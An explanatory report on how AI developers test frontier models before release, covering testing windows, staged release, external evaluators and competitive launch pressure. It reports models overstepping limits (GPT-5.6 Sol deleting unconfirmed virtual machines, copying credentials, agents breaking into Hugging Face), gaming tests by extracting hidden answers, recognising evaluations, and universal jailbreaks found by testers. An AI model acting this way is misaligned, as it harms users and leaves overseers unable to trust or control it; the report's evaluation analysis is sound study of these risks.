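# Releasing AI models before testing is complete: launch pressure, testing windows and staged release

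## From finished training to general release: the steps and who decides

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models and offer them to the public as chat assistants, coding tools, or a service that other firms build into their own products. Before releasing a new model to customers, a company tests it for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. It also tests for bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. The results should determine which safeguards the model needs and whether the company can release it at all.

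The testing window is the number of days between testers' first access to a model and the release decision. A company may shorten it to meet a fixed launch date, respond to a rival's new model or reach a revenue target.

Large developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which test results call for which safeguards, or for holding a model back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of concern, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. For computer attacks, High means roughly that a model removes a bottleneck to attacking at scale. Critical means, among other things, that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. Such a rule creates a release gate, a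 decision point at which a model has to meet stated conditions before more people get access. Whether the risks are small enough is a judgement, so the decision depends heavily on who makes it and on what evidence.

### From checkpoint to general release

There is a public record of almost every step leading to the release of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Most of it is in two system cards, which are reports a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when a small group of users got access, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, when everyone else did.

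Testing often begins before the final model exists. During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and testers can start on the late ones. This gives them extra days, but the version they test may differ from the one customers get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, evaluated two pre-release checkpoints of Sol, plus a variant that OpenAI calls "railfree". Versions can also diverge after release. In August, OpenAI put a new Sol into ChatGPT while users of Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July version. The product name alone therefore does not identify which version a test result applies to, and OpenAI distinguishes the two by month in the card for that update, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

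The developer's own staff run the internal tests. The simplest are automated question sets, fixed lists of problems that software can pose and grade. One set OpenAI used has 350 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1% on it, OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, and Sol scored 55.5%.

In long agent tasks, which are closer to real work, testers give the model tools and a goal and let it run for hours or days. OpenAI had Sol search for exploitable flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Over campaigns of several days, Sol found credible flaws and some of the parts needed for an attack, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence for placing the model below Critical.

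In red-teaming, people (and now other AI systems) try to make the model misbehave or get past its protections. Uplift trials measure how much the model helps people do something dangerous, typically by giving one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then comparing how far each gets.

The uplift trial comes closest to testing the biological risk described in OpenAI's framework, which is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It also gets the least coverage in the June card, where OpenAI mentions earlier laboratory studies and says further ones might change its conclusion. OpenAI rated all three models High as a precaution, after results on three of four question sets exceeded the warning thresholds. That is a sensible way to treat missing evidence, but the same gap would be a poor reason to call a model safe.

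All of these results depend on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to get a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that its evaluations give a lower bound, and that more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out behaviour its testers never saw. A short testing window therefore weakens even completed tests, because staff have less time for elicitation.

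Around the same time, employees may start using the model for their own work, which is called internal deployment. This can reveal behaviour that no question set would. One user at OpenAI authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them, picked three others without the user's confirmation, and ran a destructive clean-up on those. In another case, it copied login credentials from one machine to another without permission. OpenAI found that Sol took actions this severe more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

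OpenAI has since made internal use a formal stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI made these changes after its AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July.

External evaluators are private or government organisations, independent of the developer, that test the model. Besides SecureBio's work, the June card covers work by Irregular, a security laboratory that tests hacking ability; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage; and METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete unaided. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest.

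METR still depends on the developer's help. It caught Sol cheating on its tasks so often that it did not consider its main measurement robust. It relied instead on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI shared, and judged from these that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Such an outside opinion is useful, but it can only be as good as the material the company provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies often give evaluators limited access. Many evaluators can only send prompts and read the responses, with little technical information and little time. This is likely to lead to false negatives, meaning that dangerous abilities go undetected.

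Safeguard tests check whether the protections hold if a model is capable of harm. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the models to refuse certain requests, added classifiers (smaller programs that watch a conversation and can block an answer), and set up reviews of suspicious accounts. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that defeat the protections across many different requests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, a measure of computing time, on an automated search for them. The best jailbreak it found initially let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, but none after OpenAI added further protections.

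The result of zero applies to one known attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran several rounds of its own testing, with information about the safeguards that no real attacker would have. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. According to OpenAI, the company worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, and UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

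Then the company writes up the results and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its system card as a public summary of an internal report, without details that could help attackers. In the June card, OpenAI gives the evaluators' findings but not the dates on which they got access, which outsiders need to judge the testing window. The July card gives one such date, 3 June, for four private red-teaming organisations.

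OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two steps. It opened a limited preview to selected users or organisations on 26 June, then made the model available to any customer, known as general release, on 9 July. This is a short example of staged release, in which a developer gives access to successively larger groups, with a release gate between stages. OpenAI made a separate decision at each gate, determining in June that the safeguards were sufficient for the preview and in July that they were sufficient for general release.

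### Who advises and who can stop a launch

The groups involved in a release decision have very unequal powers. Product leaders plan the launch and usually have a date in mind. Safety staff run the tests and write up the evidence. They can raise concerns, but in most companies they cannot block a release, and a reorganisation can change their standing. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

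OpenAI has an internal board above the safety staff, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, this group reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", so executives can launch a model against the group's advice or hold back one that the group considers safe enough.

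Next, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported in 2024 that the committee would have authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Formally, it is the only body at OpenAI that can overrule the executives on a release date. In practice, that power depends on what the committee knows and when. Peters also reported that company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so its members hear about a model from the people whose decision they are meant to check. In November 2026, OpenAI used looser wording, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves it unclear whether every release reaches either of them.

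OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. For each model it does deploy, OpenAI commits to documenting why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undo that reasoning. Having to write the reasoning down imposes some discipline and lets later readers check the decision, though it does not stop a launch.

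These are one company's rules, and the 2025 division of roles may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was redrafting the Preparedness Framework.

External evaluators can only advise. OpenAI had the final say, and it went ahead with general release while UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks and expected more. The decision may have been defensible, since OpenAI argues that some such jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that the aim is to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Attacks that testers develop within hours are hard to reconcile with that aim.

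Evaluators can still publish their findings. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models from inside the company. Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

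The US government was the outside party that most visibly changed the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities ahead of time, and it explains in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it began with a limited preview at their request. It added that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. OpenAI could in principle have declined the request, but it held back general access for about two weeks while testing continued.

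The final decision on a launch thus normally rests with executives who are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. How does that pressure shorten the testing window? If a company launches before testing is finished, what does a staged release protect against, and what does it miss? Do developers keep their promises about testing when a launch date is at stake, given that they wrote most of these rules for themselves?

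## How much testing time a release needs

Testers can find a serious flaw within hours, as UK AISI did with its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and one working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability takes much longer. When a model fails a test, testers must work out whether it cannot do the task or whether they prompted it badly, gave it the wrong tools or wrote a faulty test.

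In a day, a team can run ready-made question sets and try attacks that worked on earlier models. In a week, a team that arrives with finished tests can run them and investigate the strangest results. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in about a week, between 2 and 9 April 2026, according to miclchen's compilation of public records, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Four weeks leaves time to write tests for the specific model and fix them when they break. Several months leave time for trials with human participants and for specialists to learn the model well enough to find things nobody had thought to test for.

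The evidence that testing needs months rests largely on one account of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Testers had up to six months with the model, and a person familiar with the work told the Financial Times that they discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 supports the long testing period, as it says the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch. The recruitment date doesn't show when testers found the dangerous capabilities, so the two-month figure still depends on an unnamed source. It is also unclear whether testers with today's tools would have needed two months.

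### What short access leaves out

Charnock and colleagues classify evaluation time frames by what evaluators can do in them. They discuss two time frames in detail, one to three weeks and 20 business days or more. They mention only that access of less than a week happens in practice, but the limits they describe for three weeks apply even more strongly to these shorter periods.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can use basic prompting, public benchmarks (standard problem sets) and familiar red-teaming methods. This is often enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually don't have time to design new methods, adapt old ones, repeat failed tests or build a custom scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it take many steps towards a goal). With at least 20 business days, a figure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose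 AI, evaluators can do all of this and repeat their tests often enough to get stable results.

Short access produces false negatives because a failed test looks the same whatever caused the failure. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, indicates the size of the problem. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. After reading many failed runs by hand, METR found seven faulty tasks, which were ambiguous or relied on tools the model did not have. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

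The change was small compared with the measurement's uncertainty range (75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and did not alter METR's view of the risk. METR also warns that checking only the failures biases the correction upwards. But an evaluator with no time to read the failures would have reported the lower figure with no reason to doubt it.

Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator has the same number of staff in a short window as in a long one, so more days mean more expert hours. A larger team could do some kinds of work in one week instead of four, such as reading transcripts, but other steps have to happen in order. For example, when a test breaks, evaluators have to repair it before they can run it again.

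Deeper access to a model can make up for some of the lost testing time. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word need fewer repeated attempts to measure how likely an answer is. Extra documents about the model help less in a short window, because evaluators are unlikely to have time to use them.

### Twenty business days, and then five

As an illustration, the table shows one reasonable way for a single team to divide 20 business days, and what the team could keep if it had only five. Real teams overlap these tasks, for instance by starting to read transcripts as soon as the first runs finish.

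| Task | In 20 days | In 5 days | What the short version loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Days 1–3 | Day 1 | Slack for failed access or a changed checkpoint |
| Elicitation, with existing tests | Days 4–8 | Days 2–3 | Comparison of different prompts, tools and scaffolds |
| Building new tests | Days 9–13 | None | Any test made for this particular model |
| Re-running failures | Days 14–15 | None | The check on whether the model or the test was at fault |
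| Reading transcripts | Days 16–18 | Day 4, a sample | Cheating and odd behaviour that automatic grading overlooks |
| Writing up | Days 19–20 | Day 5 | Time for the developer to question the findings and act on them |

Setting up an external evaluation can go wrong for mundane reasons. Anthropic once said that working with METR required significant engineering support on its side. A commenter on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, apparently with inside knowledge, said this was because Anthropic was overhauling its deployment systems while the evaluators needed steady, high-volume access, and because both organisations kept changing their contact people. If such problems take up two days, a team with 20 days for testing still has 18, but a team with five has only three.

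During elicitation, evaluators look for the point at which extra effort stops helping. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, its largest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is good evidence that a bigger budget would not have revealed much more. METR was less sure about scaffolds. OpenAI's own scaffold and a simpler alternative both seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, but infrastructure problems kept METR from comparing them on exactly the same tasks. The evaluation took two weeks, according to miclchen.

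The largest loss in the five-day version is the week of building new tests. Without it, testers can only compare the new model with its predecessors on tests designed for the predecessors. This will catch a model that is much better at a known dangerous task, but it will probably miss an ability that nobody has written a test for, and finding such abilities is a main reason to test a new model.

The last two days matter because the developer needs time to review the evaluators' report and respond to the findings. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential information, and METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the results arrive the evening before launch, the developer can only go ahead or call off the launch.

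### What a clean result proves

Even a well-designed test covers only a sample of what a model will do. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each task, and testers run *n* independent tasks. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence level, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

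After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million clean runs. By the same formula, 3,000 runs would have a 74% chance of missing a flaw that causes one failure in every 10,000 tasks, or about 1,000 failures a day in use.

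These figures are optimistic because they assume that every run is independent. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes about 2,400 automated investigations in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour. They came from about 770 starting instructions, each used three times. If all 2,400 had been independent and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 0.13%. If repeats of an instruction nearly always give the same result, the effective number of runs is closer to 770 and the limit would be about 0.39%, or 39,000 failures a day in the example above. Anthropic writes that its sample is so much smaller than real use that it is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

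The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles. And it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers, which is doubtful for recent models. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was a test, the model picked correctly 80% of the time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating the test will only make the misleading result look more certain.

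In tests for dangerous abilities, testers look for successes, and long tasks give very small samples. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for samples this small, but the exact formula still works. If a model fails all five long hacking tasks it attempts, its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 45%. Testers can run long tasks in parallel if the developer supplies enough capacity, but someone still has to read what happened in each.

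### What evaluators could not do

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo explained why in a summary that Anthropic printed in the system card. In preliminary tests Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour meant little. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and that these would take significant time to develop. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developer's).

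Lack of time was only part of the problem, since the existing tests had stopped being informative and Apollo had no time to replace them. To its credit, Anthropic acknowledges that the testing was inconclusive, but it released the model anyway.

UK AISI did reach findings on the same model, Opus 4.6, in three working days. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances. It also reported that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not looked at other routes to harm. More time would have helped with both limitations, but less with UK AISI's other concern, that a model might sabotage work extremely rarely or wait until it was confident of not being caught.

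METR mostly reports its time limits in notes about method. Its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, says that it did most of the work in a single week. It had three weeks with GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said OpenAI had given evaluators much more access than usual and that METR could do a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. She also credited improvements in METR's methods, so the extra time alone does not explain the gain. SecureBio's policy is to publish how long it had access and, if the access was too limited, the likely effect on its judgement. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a clean result came from thorough or hurried testing.

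### The case for shorter windows

AI systems now do much of the testing themselves, which gives developers a good argument for shorter testing windows. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched 20 AI auditors at once, pooled their findings, had a model propose 20 new lines of inquiry, and launched another 20 auditors to pursue them. It repeated this about fifty times. The process shortened some of the work that the schedule above assigns to new tests and repeated failures. It also helped establish that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests to make controlled drugs but sometimes complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an exam question.

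In a much smaller pilot, Anthropic gave the auditor a simulated desktop with ordinary office software, and it found kinds of misuse that were rare or absent in text conversations. In one case the model filled a spreadsheet with instructions for producing mustard gas. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, gave similar results in the same pilot, so the weakness had already reached customers. Thousands more text conversations would probably have missed it, and somebody had to think of testing the model in a different setting to find it.

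Automated auditors also need checking. Anthropic tried its methods on models it had deliberately made dangerous, and the automatic scores alone did not always distinguish these from models that were merely erratic, so human reviewers also had to read the records. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* objects that most of the published testing was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. That is somewhat unfair, since Anthropic reports reading the worst-scoring transcripts by hand and used graders from three developers when comparing its model with rivals. But in the main audit, a version of Opus 4.5 both conducted the investigations and scored them, so a blind spot in that model could affect both steps. Automation justifies giving less time to running tests, but it does much less to reduce the time needed to read the results and decide what to test next.

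Small updates can also need less testing time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of a justified shortcut. METR had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to bring the dangers it was looking for, so it mainly had to check that the new model was no more than a modest improvement. The time horizon had risen only from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, which confirmed this. Charnock and colleagues allow 20 business days even for minor updates, which seems more than a case like this needs.

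The short cut has conditions, though. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model and whether it knew of better elicitation methods, and did not verify them. Faults in the earlier tests also carry over. The seven faulty tasks lowered the estimates for both models by about the same proportion, so comparing the models would not have exposed them. An old assessment also goes out of date. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was a time horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. By June, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

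Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer evaluation takes up the developer's staff and may delay the release, and that the model can change so much in 20 business days that evaluators end up testing the wrong version. Customers also wait longer for a better product. Some of this is avoidable, because much of the preparation can happen well before a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators spent four weeks studying the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, on a timetable unconnected to any release. Evaluators with standing access can build their tests and fix technical problems in advance. They would still need to repeat the most important tests on the final version, but that takes days rather than weeks.

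The strongest objection to longer testing is that more time does not fix a bad test. In June 2026, for example, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's main measurement of the model unreliable. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts are discarded.

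Another two weeks of the same test would have produced more cheating and the same dispute about how to count it. The test also had few difficult tasks left. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Improving the test has helped METR in the past. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take eight hours or more, which made its estimates for recent models noticeably more precise.

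Better tests take time to build, and testers often learn that they need one only after the old one stops working on the model. METR thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts may affect how often models cheat, and it could investigate this with more time. Other questions require more access. METR says a conventional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether training is teaching models to hide their misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring, because that requires examining the developer's internal systems closely.

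METR (2024) recommended that when an early result comes close to a danger threshold, developers should in many cases pause and develop more thorough tests before going further. They can follow that advice only if they can delay the launch.

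## How launch pressure shortens testing

Everyone in a company can see the harm from postponing a launch. Customers wait, a rival gets the headlines, and the sales team has to change its plans. But an extra week of testing may find nothing. This imbalance can shorten the testing window even when nobody wants to skip a test. It does so in several ways, each with signs that a launch manager or an outsider can look for.

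### A fixed date and a late model

Testing comes last, so delays earlier in the project shorten it unless the launch date moves. Suppose a company plans to finish training on 1 May and launch on 29 May, which leaves four weeks for tests. If training runs three weeks over and the launch date stays the same, testers have one week, although nobody decided that one week was enough. The sign of this problem is a launch date that managers set before testing began and did not move when the model arrived late.

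The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." To meet the launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing started.

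The preparations for testing confirm that OpenAI's preparedness team was working back from a fixed date while still waiting for the model. The party invitations also show that OpenAI expected to launch, but they are weaker evidence because companies have to book events in advance. A member of the team, who also spoke anonymously but defended the company, said he realised that the timing would be tight and raised it with company leaders in April. To make up for lost days, the team sensibly held dry runs so that it could start testing the moment it had the model, and it booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

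The team and OpenAI's leaders agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Other developers could use the same fallback to keep a launch date without releasing the newest checkpoint. But it only helps if testers find something alarming, and a short testing window makes that less likely.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The member of the preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it.

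OpenAI and the employees who complained agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether finishing the planned tests in a week was good enough. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were objecting to the process rather than to a danger they had found. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

### A rival's next model

Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). It focused on o3, which OpenAI was about to release, and contrasted those few days with the six months testers had for GPT-4.

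According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said testing was shortened because OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who had worked on o3 blamed demand for the technology, telling reporters "they want it out faster," according to Windows Central.

A rival can shorten a company's testing window by prompting it to launch earlier than planned or by making it unwilling to postpone. The clearest sign of this pressure is a launch date that changes soon after a competitor's announcement. Two launches in the same week are much weaker evidence, because companies can finish similar models at the same time by chance.

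The Financial Times' sources also said that OpenAI was leaving out some of its slowest tests. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by training versions of its models further on, for example, biological data, to see how much they could help someone who did the same. These tests require custom data, computing time and outside experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done them only with older, less capable models, and its safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model.

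Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard requires giving models extra training for these tests. Automation is a fair answer to the complaint about short testing times but a poor one to the complaint about adapted models, because running more tests on the ordinary model does not show what someone could train it to do.

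### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical explanation of why competitors cut back on safety even when all of them want to avoid a disaster. The paper models a race to build the first very powerful AI system. It does not address product launches, but companies that give up testing time to launch sooner are making a similar trade.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

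A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team that drops all its precautions gains only one point in the race, which will seldom change who wins.

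Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* to that team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

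*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With *n* teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each team is making its best choice given what the others do, so none of them is being reckless.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

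| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, adding teams always increases the danger. The one exception, elsewhere in the model, is that adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

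In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because any more caution would let the second team overtake it. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, so they often know roughly how close their rivals are.

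This result assumes that even a tiny lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes that assumption and finds that teams compete harder when they discover they are close, and less when they discover they are far apart. Product launches are closer to this second model, because a company that launches two weeks after its rival loses some customers and attention but not the whole market. The original model therefore probably overestimates the pressure on an ordinary launch.

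Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the second company's AI model can also do harm once customers have it. It also assumes that a disaster affects all the firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A company that releases a flawed AI model can leave customers or strangers to bear much of the damage, which gives it less reason to be careful. Finally, the teams in the model know their own safety level. A real company needs tests to estimate it, so cutting testing also leaves the company knowing less about how much risk it is taking.

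More recent models confirm some of these results and complicate others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two of them. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms keep racing if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to hold back, in apparent conflict with the idea that ignorance is safer. The situations differ, though, because the teams in *Racing to the precipice* make a single choice, while firms that slow down over a long period need some way to know that their rival is doing the same.

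### Do people behave like this?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested racing behaviour in 338 participants, matched in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved one and a half steps for a higher payoff. Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

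Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were nearly twice as high.

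The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. The link between race position and unsafe choices was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Both results also come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The participants were not executives, and an unsafe choice harmed only the player who made it. Still, the copying effect resembles the behavior that sources described to the Financial Times, with OpenAI setting its pace by what Meta, Google and xAI were doing.

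Governments can reason the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. Officials who accept this argument are less likely to help companies that want more time for testing.

### Revenue targets and stock-market listings

A company can feel pressure to launch even without a rival close behind, because a new model brings in new customers and investors expect growth. Signs of this pressure include a launch scheduled just before a funding round or the end of a financial quarter, and managers who justify the date by citing sales.

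*AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, a May 2025 CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, covers Meta, Google and OpenAI. More than a dozen AI professionals in Silicon Valley described to CNBC a shift from research towards products that make money. Former employees said companies were giving up research and safety checks to build products, and that staff faced ever tighter timelines. In a February 2025 memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products".

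This is useful evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but it is less specific than the accounts of GPT-4o and o3. Much of it concerns research groups losing influence to product groups rather than cuts to testing. One of the named critics, James White of CalypsoAI, has a commercial interest in the subject because his company audits AI models for safety and security.

Plans to go public added to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported in June that, within two weeks, both companies had published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models and filed confidential paperwork to go public. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* said they were trying to convince investors that they were growing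 fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. That week, Anthropic released updated models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals. Customers can therefore press a company to loosen a model's safeguards as well as to release it sooner.

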